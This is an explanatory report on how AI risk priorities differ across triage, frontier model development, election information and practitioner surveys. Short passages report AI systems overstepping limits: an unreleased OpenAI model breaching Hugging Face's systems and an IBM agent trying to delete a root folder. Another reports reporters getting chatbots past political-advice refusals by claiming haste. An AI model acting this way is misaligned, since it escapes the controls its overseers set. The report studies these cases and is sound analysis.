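Accuracy and fairness can conflict when the measure is sound and urgent places are scarce. Suppose a program misses 10% of heart attacks in men and 20% in women, because women's symptoms fit the usual pattern less often. The department is full, so it can reduce the gap only by moving places from men to women. If it moves 100 places from men who each have a 4% chance of a heart attack to women who each have a 3% chance, staff will find three more heart attacks in women and miss four more in men. Some people would accept that exchange for equal protection, but more patients would die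 overall. A blood test that detected heart damage in patients with vague symptoms could help the women without taking places from the men.

Bias in triage is difficult to rule out with the usual checks. In their 2026 study of Epic's model, Wong and colleagues compared its accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no differences beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group. But they counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, the overlooked patients count as not having sepsis, and the model's failure to flag them counts as correct.

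Racial bias in triage is a realistic concern, because Sax and colleagues found that nurses were more likely to under-triage Black patients than White ones. ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for White patients. There were so few errors that the true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than the rate for White patients to 14 points higher.

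### What safety bodies and physicians rank first

ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, publishes two annual lists of dangers, and AI is at the top of both for 2026. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* puts chatbots ahead of sudden losses of access to electronic systems and of fake or substandard medical products. ECRI's experts found that chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses and invented body parts. One chatbot approved a placement for a surgical electrode that could have burned the patient. ECRI tested general chatbots but not health products such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* (2026).

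The other list, in ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026), covers all threats to patient safety. AI in diagnosis ranks first because it could lead to missed, delayed or incorrect diagnoses. Staff shortages rank seventh, and keeping patients in emergency departments because no ward has a bed ranks ninth. Both raise the threshold for escalating any patient's care. ECRI discusses bias under the AI entries, not as a separate entry on either list, and says it can distort a system's answers and worsen existing disparities.

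These rankings rely heavily on expert judgement because nobody keeps a central count of AI errors in health care. In August 2026, ECRI reported a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were not sure whether they had. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. In December the FDA hired ECRI to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, which should eventually provide better figures.

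Practising physicians give a different answer when the question is broader. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians. Patient privacy was the only one of ten areas in which more of them expected AI to do harm than good, and most expected it to improve diagnosis. The difference probably reflects how they use AI. Summarising research was the most common use, at 39%, followed by several kinds of paperwork, while only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. A program that writes up visit notes is more likely to expose private patient information than to miss a heart attack. Even so, 88% said that independent validation of a tool's safety and effectiveness was important before they adopted it, slightly more than the 86% who said the same of data privacy.

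### Lost skill and dependence

The long-run concern physicians raise most often is deskilling, the loss of abilities they no longer practise. In the AMA survey, 70% were somewhat or very concerned that students and junior doctors would lose skills, but only 28% were that concerned about losing their own.

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced physicians at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. When working without the AI, physicians found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before its introduction, but in only 22.4% in the three months after. If the AI caused that fall, then within a few months it had weakened skills that physicians had built up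 over years.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises critics' reasons to doubt that it did: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, the researchers did not report how long the physicians spent looking, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial then followed the same physicians before, during and after they used such a system. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 procedures by 13 physicians and measured how often the physicians found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

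| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced physicians while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced physicians, the result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise. A loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31% therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible. Most of the physicians used the AI for only about 100 procedures, so the study provides little evidence about physicians who train with it for years. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

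Neither study tested triage, and skills may fade differently when the task is to notice that a patient in a crowded waiting room looks seriously ill. The effect of losing that skill depends on when clinicians need to work without AI. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 American physicians did better on cases that generalists had referred to specialists when they had access to an AI model than with conventional resources alone. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) discusses the possibility that physician supervision sometimes makes an AI system less accurate, because physicians can misjudge when to trust it. If so, maintaining physicians' skills so that they can correct the AI is less useful than most physicians assume.

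Clinicians would still need those skills when the machine stops working. ECRI ranks being unprepared for a loss of electronic systems second among its technology hazards. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, so that alerts could not influence the clinicians whose decisions they were measuring, but they could not because the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients. In an outage, staff who had lost the habit of spotting sepsis themselves would miss more cases, so the long-run loss of skill would lead to the same harm that clinicians already put first.

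## Frontier model development: why catastrophe comes first

Customers may use one frontier model to screen job applicants, ask about chest pain and plan chemistry experiments, so the company that trains it can't list and rank its possible mistakes as a hospital can with triage software. The company's safety staff therefore tend to start with the model's abilities and look for those that could cause the most damage in any setting.

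At worst, a frontier model could harm far more people than an AI system used in hiring, driving or triage. The crash that led to the end of Cruise's robotaxi business injured one woman. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen might contribute to millions of deaths, and it would give the same help to every user who got past its safeguards. If someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, the developer could not take them back. No such catastrophe has happened, so developers have no accident record to learn from and must decide in advance which risks to prepare for.

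### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 2025) contains the most explicit rules for making that decision. OpenAI has since begun rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but was still using it to rate a new model in September 2026.

OpenAI "tracks" some capabilities, which means that it tests new frontier models for them and prepares safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that passes five tests:

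1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with so little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
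5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

The three areas that currently qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The table shows how the tests apply to a biased hiring model and to a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

| Test | Biased screening of applicants | Help with a biological weapon |
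|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Clear path to lost jobs, but not to severe harm | Yes: a novice follows the model's instructions |
| Measurable | Yes, with matched applications | Partly, by testing the model on each stage of the work |
| Severe | Probably not | Yes |
| Net new | Doubtful | Yes, if novices could not do it in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually neither | Yes: nobody can recall a released pathogen |

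Bias is easier to measure than weapons risk, since researchers can send a model thousands of matched applications but can't stage an attack. Bias falls short mainly on severity. If each wrongly rejected applicant lost $10,000, a biased model would have to wrongly reject 20 million people to do $200 billion of damage. Most of the lost wages would go to whoever got the jobs instead, so the loss to the economy would be smaller.

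Whether the harm is net new is more debatable. Recruiters discriminated long before 2021, but none of them could apply the same prejudice to millions of applicants for a few cents each. Even if bias counted as net new, it would not make the list, because a risk has to pass all five tests.

Missed medical emergencies come closer to qualifying. If people asked chatbots 500 million questions about symptoms in a year and one answer in 100,000 led to a death, 5,000 people would die. OpenAI's definition leaves open whether deaths spread over a year count together. But web searches were already misleading sick people in 2021, so this harm probably wouldn't qualify either.

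Frontier developers also have a reason to put catastrophe first that doesn't depend on the size of the harm. A missed heart attack results from a model's failure, and better models tend to make fewer errors. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, some of the newest models showed no significant racial gap. But OpenAI tracks what models do well, and a better model is more useful to someone making a biological weapon, so that danger grows as models improve unless developers add safeguards.

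The tests require a harm to be plausible but don't consider how likely it is. An engineer using ISO 26262 can exclude a lethal fault by rating the driving situation "incredible", while OpenAI can include an unprecedented event if someone can explain how it would happen. OpenAI's approach is sensible for risks whose probability nobody can measure, but a catastrophe's inclusion on its list is not evidence that the catastrophe is likely.

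The tests also exclude some long-run risks. The disappearance of entry-level jobs could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would happen gradually and governments could try to remedy it. OpenAI's framework therefore prioritises sudden or irreversible disasters over long-run risks in general.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered persuasion, with a top threshold of a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025 because it didn't fit the new criteria. The company now relies on product rules, such as a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and on investigations of influence operations. It argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond, but objected that this "does not get OpenAI off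 the hook". The objection is a good one, because a company can measure how persuasive its models are even if a public response is also needed.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, also concentrates on catastrophic risks. Anthropic describes these as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", but gives no number of deaths. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 people could count as catastrophic under SB 53 but fall far short of OpenAI's threshold.

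Anthropic has no list of tests like OpenAI's. It names capabilities that would call for stronger protection, including the ability to:

- help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
- replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19
- commit sabotage inside an organisation that relies heavily on AI
- automate the work of large research teams, including AI research itself

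Automated research harms nobody directly, but Anthropic and OpenAI include it because it could make every other danger arrive too quickly for people to respond. Car engineers call a similar problem poor controllability. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Progress compounds, so doubling its speed squares the annual gain. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double speed.

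Developers' promises about preventing catastrophe have also become more conditional. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. OpenAI likewise allows itself to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor and the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully.

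The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with the EU's code for general-purpose models. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. That version added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. The two companies build similar models, so their disagreement suggests that the criteria leave a lot to judgement. Neither company has a threshold for discrimination.

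### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. It is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks its safety chapter may indicate what other countries will come to expect of developers. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, broadly the most advanced ones. Developers that sign it must always assess four dangers:

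- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) groups under public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. But they have some discretion over which of the risks they find count as systemic. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, so biased hiring can qualify, but it isn't guaranteed to.

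The AI Act's definition of systemic risk gives a developer grounds to leave out bias. A systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. If many employers used a model biased against older applicants, the bias could spread at scale. But small models discriminate too, as Gao and colleagues' hiring test showed, so a developer could argue that bias has little to do with advanced capabilities.

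Early drafts of the Code listed large-scale discrimination as a risk that every developer had to assess. In March 2025, the third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act complained to the European Commission that the draft made attention to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, and so narrowed a law they had already agreed. The final Code partly addresses this complaint by requiring developers to search more widely for risks, but it leaves discrimination off the compulsory list.

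One defence of this arrangement is that the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models, not the products other companies build with them. Whoever builds a hiring tool chooses its instructions and criteria, so it makes sense to regulate bias in the tool. But the AI Act's duties for hiring tools don't start until December 2027, and bias in the underlying model can affect every tool built on it.

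The Code also requires OpenAI to assess manipulation, which the company's own Preparedness Framework leaves out. In a separate document published in May 2026 on how it complies with the Code and California law, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Training pauses and delays

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two danger levels. The company paused training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Free Press Journal reports that a different, unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

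OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Cyberattacks by AI are therefore no longer only a long-run risk, although the Hugging Face breach was nowhere near a catastrophe.

Anthropic announced a delay of its own in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident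 had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's delay may make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The likely reason for the small effect is that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so it can begin the postponed run with better methods.

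Lifland expects more from another Anthropic measure, a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland predicts would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide ranges.

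Anthropic also wanted the six-week delay to improve security, which makes theft less likely even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But the delay gives governments and researchers only an estimated two to three more days.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. The newsletter still accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already mentioned one of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some newer models until its misuse filters improve, but it launched others on 9 November. The delay is decent evidence that the company will give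 up some speed to reduce catastrophic risk, but only weak evidence of how much.

### Wrong voting information

Everyday errors don't lead to pauses like these. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When someone asked about voting in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

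Anthropic's models are among the strongest available, so general capability did not prevent these mistakes. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the nonprofit ran part of the test through an interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

Estimates of the overall error rate vary widely. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a study by the start-up Forum AI in which almost 40% of answers about the election contained at least one factual error. Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of all answers. The two groups probably asked different questions and counted errors differently.

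Even the lower error rates matter when millions of people ask. Innovating for the Public Good judged that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. If 10 million people each received one answer about voting, 590,000 would get one with such an error. If one in 50 of those people failed to vote as a result, 11,800 votes would be lost. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers deaths, injuries and economic damage, so no number of lost votes would meet it.

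Companies also make weaker promises about such errors than about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI commits to keeping a model with a dangerous capability off the market until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. In its election policy, Anthropic says it will "continue to invest in making Claude more evenhanded", but that promise includes no error rate that would delay a release. OpenAI and Google also published election policies for their chatbots, while Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok, did not.

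Safeguards against political advice were easy to get around. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI at first declined to recommend candidates, but produced lists when NPR's reporters said they were in a hurry. This is a less serious failure than a wrong deadline, because many voters would find a list that matched their stated views helpful. Still, a reporter needed only two or three messages to get past these safeguards, while Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways past its safeguards against weapons.

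The companies reply that their frameworks cover only part of their safety work. Anthropic says it also considers other risks important, and that its Usage Policy and its research on social effects deal with some of them. OpenAI says it also works on many smaller harms, and that it set a high bar for its framework so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. These are good reasons to have a separate document for catastrophe, but they don't explain why promises about other harms should be looser. A usage policy mainly restricts what customers may do, so it does little for a voter who asks about a deadline and gets a wrong answer.

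A better defence is that developers can correct everyday errors after release. Microsoft told NPR that it had already improved Copilot's answers about elections, but no company could undo a pandemic by updating its model. This justifies stricter checks before release for weapons than for most factual mistakes. The argument is less convincing for errors about voter registration deadlines, because a correction doesn't help someone who has already missed the deadline.

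## How practitioners' priorities change with the setting

There are good reasons to prioritize preventing discrimination in hiring and missed emergencies in triage, but they don't show that the people who build these systems do so. The most direct test of whether priorities change with the setting is several years old. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed a sample of 743 people matched to the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for AI models) and 175 AI practitioners. Excluding everyone who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

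### Four imagined systems

The respondents read about four AI systems, which Jakesch and colleagues had classed as high-stakes or low-stakes using pilot surveys. One high-stakes system predicted whether a patient had a disease, and the other predicted whether a bank's loan applicant would repay. One low-stakes system matched adverts to web users, and the other recommended films on a streaming service.

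Respondents rated how important seven values were for these systems. The table shows how much the ratings differed from those for banking, after adjusting for who answered. Neighbouring answers, such as "very important" and "extremely important", appear to be 0.25 apart on this scale.

| Value | Medical | Advertising | Streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | not significant | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Accountability | not significant | −0.05 | −0.18 |
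| Transparency | not significant | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Performance | +0.04 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Safety | +0.06 | not significant | −0.09 |
| Privacy | not significant | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Autonomy | +0.10 | not significant | not significant |

Most values mattered more to respondents when the stakes were high. The differences were modest, and the largest was about three-quarters of a step on the answer scale. But respondents rated safety about as important for adverts as for loans, and they rated autonomy noticeably higher only in medicine.

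Jakesch and colleagues also asked what developers should do if treating everyone equally made a system's predictions less accurate. Respondents tended to choose accuracy for the medical and streaming systems, and equal treatment for the banking and advertising systems. Each person answered this question about only one system, and the researchers randomised the order of the systems, so the setting probably caused the difference.

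The size of the stakes can't explain this result, because each choice won in one high-stakes setting and one low-stakes setting, so the kind of harm must matter too. An inaccurate diagnosis can hurt any patient, while an unfair lender shuts particular people out of buying a home or starting a business. A film service has few opportunities to treat anyone unfairly, so people may just want good recommendations. Advertising is harder to explain, though adverts for jobs and housing can also leave people out. These explanations are guesses, because the study did not analyse people's reasons.

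The question also implies that making a system fairer makes it less accurate, which isn't always true. The software that Obermeyer's team examined became fairer when it measured patients' needs more accurately.

These results pool all three groups, and only about one respondent in nine was a practitioner. Practitioners rated most values, including fairness, lower than the public did. But when respondents picked the five most important of twelve values for AI in general, practitioners picked fairness more often than the public did. Among the public, 76% picked safety. The two findings on fairness are compatible because picking five values measures only their relative importance. Politics accounts for some of the difference over fairness, since 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal, twice the share among the public.

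Most of the practitioners came from an open call on Twitter, and they didn't need experience in medicine or banking to take part. The survey is therefore good evidence that people judge AI systems differently in different settings, but it doesn't show what a bank's developers work on first.

Language models follow a similar pattern. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), models rated responsible AI values as most important in medicine, followed by banking. They generally rated the values higher than people did, and they agreed more closely with practitioners than with the public. A company that asks a model what its users care about may therefore get an answer closer to the views of its developers than to those of its users.

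### What developers of AI agents fix first

Research on practitioners at work consists mostly of interviews. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, but that companies' toolkits and guidelines rarely fitted particular applications or domains. Developers therefore often have to decide for themselves which harms matter most in their setting. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

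*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how 35 IBM developers of AI agents made these decisions. The agents use software tools and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Most were for customer support, information technology or internal corporate services, and only one was for health care.

Before the interviews, each developer chose, from eight principles, the three that most concerned them for their own product. Twenty-four developers chose performance and testing, 20 chose transparency, 19 reliability and safety, 18 privacy and security, and 17 accountability. Only three chose human, social and environmental wellbeing, which covers job losses, and only two chose fairness.

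The four developers who worked on finance and banking all chose transparency. Three also chose performance and testing, and none chose fairness. Jakesch and colleagues, by contrast, found that people tended to prefer fairness to performance in a bank's system. The tasks may explain the difference, because "banking" covers tasks with very different harms. The imagined bank in that study was rejecting loan applicants, while one of the IBM agents answered questions about credit cards and another dealt with transactions.

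Each developer then ranked five risks that they had rated as relevant to their product. Their explanations fell into two groups. One concerned the consequences they expected if something went wrong:

- 14 considered whether the agent would do its task badly.
- 13 considered whether people would stop trusting or using it.
- 12 considered how serious a failure would be once the agent was in use.
- 11 considered legal or regulatory penalties.
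- 9 considered whether the risk mattered to clients or to current business plans.

The developer of the credit card agent said that a wrong answer was not "just a silly mistake", because it could break regulations and cost users heavily. Another developer ranked leaks of personal data high because clients were always worried about them. Harm to other people mattered in both cases, but each developer also had a business reason to prevent it.

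The other group of explanations concerned how ready the team was to deal with the risk. Fourteen developers considered how robust they thought their system already was, and nine considered how difficult a fix would be. They tended to rank risks lower when the fixes were easy. One developer worried less about agents making faulty requests to software tools, because the team had adopted a technique to reduce such errors and no longer saw them, especially with larger models. Another ranked leaks of confidential data first because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Giving mostly solved problems lower priority is sensible, because more work on them will prevent little harm.

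Ranking a risk highly didn't guarantee that anyone would fix it. Twenty-two developers said safeguards added to engineering costs, and 12 said safeguards could make the agent perform worse. Nine mentioned time pressure, and 15 said some risks belonged to another team or lay outside their job. The developer who considered mistakes about credit cards intolerable also called regulation "not really my concern".

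Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put product and business risks ahead of wider harms such as job losses and the loss of users' privacy. The evidence about jobs is indirect. Developers could rank job losses only if they had chosen the wellbeing principle, and a random draw then decided which risks they ranked, so only one developer ranked job losses, placing them fourth out of five. The study shows that few developers saw job losses as a leading concern for their product, but it doesn't show that many of them weighed job losses against other risks. Two developers ranked discriminatory actions, and both placed them last.

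The conclusion about privacy applies mainly to leaks. Fourteen developers raised the risk of an agent leaking confidential or personal information, but they said much less about how much personal data an agent has to see when it is working properly. A leak can lose a client, whereas routine access to personal data may be what makes the product useful.

One product risk, that an agent will break the rules meant to limit it, resembles a long-run risk on a small scale. Eight developers worried about this. One said that "the constraints are not really constraints", and a security team had caught another developer's agent trying to delete a computer's root folder. These developers had a reason to work on controlling AI whether or not they believed in a future catastrophe, because an agent that deletes files is already a bad product. Their usual remedies were to give the agent fewer tools, narrow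 its task or make it ask for approval, all of which also made it less useful.

All 35 developers worked for one company, which had an internal AI ethics board. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already dealt with the risks of agents, so other developers may pay less attention to those risks. The developers also described their own behaviour, and the researchers didn't check which problems their teams went on to fix.

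### Warnings on model cards

Developers also record their concerns in model cards, documents that describe what a model is for and how it may fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected more than 461,000 cards from Hugging Face. They used GPT-4o to extract and classify the risks, and checked samples by hand. They compared the results with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which compiles risks from 43 published frameworks, and with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports.

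| Type of harm | Risks named by developers | Risks named by researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

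The first row combines two categories. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of developers' risks and 27% of incidents, while technical failures and limitations made up 37% of risks and 24% of incidents. The researchers' figure in that row is what remains after subtracting the other five categories.

Developers mostly wrote about problems they could see when testing a model, such as biased answers or poor performance on long texts. Researchers gave far more space to effects on society. Malicious use and misinformation together made up 35% of incidents, compared with 14% of developers' risks and 23% of researchers'. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot in both groups, but the description fits the developers better, because malicious use made up 17% of researchers' risks, which isn't far below its 22% share of incidents.

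Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation were the most common kind of malicious use, at 15% of all incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues think developers miss such harms because the harms depend on what other people do with a model. The card for one video model warned only that it "outputs realistic faces", which would not help anyone prevent a scam.

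A gap between the columns doesn't show that one group has the wrong priorities. Journalists can easily report a deepfake or a crash, while a biased hiring rejection usually goes unnoticed. The 27% for bias and toxic content is therefore probably too low, and developers may be right to mention bias more often. The database also underrepresents gradual harms such as growing inequality. The percentages aren't weighted by severity, so an offensive image search and a fatal crash each count once.

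The same problem affects long-run risks. AI pursuing its own goals accounted for less than 1% of the risks developers named and less than 1% of incidents, but news reports can't show how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is. The cards date from July 2024 and the incidents from January 2025, before an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's own systems.

Only 9,668 model cards, about 2% of the total, contained any substantive warning about risk, and many of those repeated the wording of other cards. So the catalog is better evidence of what developers write when they document a model than of what worries them most.

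Some of the warnings left decisions about the setting to whoever used the model next. One was that users should not rely solely on the model for urgent medical decisions. Because a general model has no fixed use, much depends on the people who build products with it.

### Developers who build on other people's models

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied downstream developers through 16 interviews and a survey of 86 people. They also classified 874 events from the AI Incident Database. Survey respondents rated importance from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important).

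| Concern | Interviewees who raised it | Average importance | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable results | 8 of 16 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 of 16 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 of 16 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 of 16 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Leaks of private data | 8 of 16 | 4.55 | 2.1% |

The average scores are so close together that they give only a rough order of priorities. A developer with a deadline has to choose among dangers, but people answering a survey that asks about one danger at a time can call all of them important.

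The interviews also suggest that developers' priorities depend on the setting. Developers were especially worried about reliability when they worked in critical fields such as health care, or when the rest of a product depended on the AI. One who had built banking software said that customers in that field cared particularly about privacy. Another, who was making speech recognition for children in rural areas, worked with local organisations to collect recordings of more accents, which both fairness and accuracy required.

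Unintended use got the lowest importance score but contributed to almost a third of incidents, including cases in which employers laid people off based only on an AI system's output. One interviewee described people using software for medical purposes although it had no medical certification. A developer who sets priorities for the intended domain can therefore be unprepared when people use the product in a more dangerous one. Few of the interviewees looked for such problems at the start, and only three of the 16 described identifying users or subjects that might be especially sensitive for their software.

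The incident figures depend heavily on how researchers classify events. Rao and colleagues put each incident in a single category and found that bias and toxic content outnumbered technical failures. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues allowed an incident to count in several categories, and unreliable results were the most common by a wide margin. Both teams used almost the same set of incidents, so a claim about the most common AI harm is hard to interpret unless it comes with the counting method.

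The low rate of data leaks is also uncertain, because people may never find out that a system has exposed their information.

This study can't show how much these developers worried about long-run risks, because the interviewers steered them back to direct technical harms when they brought up superintelligence or carbon emissions. Surveys of AI researchers, by contrast, include direct questions about catastrophe. Only two of the interviewees worked on safety-critical systems, so the study also provides little evidence about people who build medical devices or driverless cars.

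### One scheduling problem, three ways of reasoning

Even in the same setting, practitioners can disagree about whether a harm is theirs to prevent. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) interviewed 11 people who developed, marketed or sold AI agents. The researchers presented three hypothetical manufacturing cases and made each one harder in stages.

In one case, an agent assigns jobs to field workers based on their past performance, location and availability. Some workers get more jobs than others, and the gap may grow because the agent keeps choosing people it has chosen before. An engineer could correct this, but the schedule would become less efficient. The interviewees next learn that employers use the agent's recommendations to help decide bonuses, promotions and dismissals. They then learn that the agent favours men, younger workers and people without children,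 and finally that some workers have gone to the press.

Roberts and Zarrin sorted the answers into three frameworks. Customer-centred answers emphasised the law, business results and the customer's right to decide. One software engineer, for example, compared the agent to a note-taking program, saying nobody would blame the program if a criminal used it to plan a robbery. Design-centred answers relied on safeguards, such as having a person review the agent's suggestions. Ethics-centred answers, such as one product manager's remark that "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," appealed to fairness or the good of society, whatever the law or the customer required.

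Most interviewees used one framework more than the others throughout, although the mix changed from case to case. The product manager gave ethics-centred answers in eight of ten stages. People in technical jobs often favoured design-centred reasoning, while product managers were split between customer-centred and ethics-centred reasoning. So two people on the same team could both notice the bias in the schedule, but one might redesign the agent while the other left the decision to the employer.

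The study interviewed 11 people, so these patterns are only suggestive. The interviewees were discussing imaginary products and had nothing to lose by choosing the more expensive answer. Sorting the answers also required a lot of judgement, and the study did not check whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. The paper quotes one engineering manager twice to illustrate design-centred reasoning, but elsewhere describes the same manager as consistently customer-focused.

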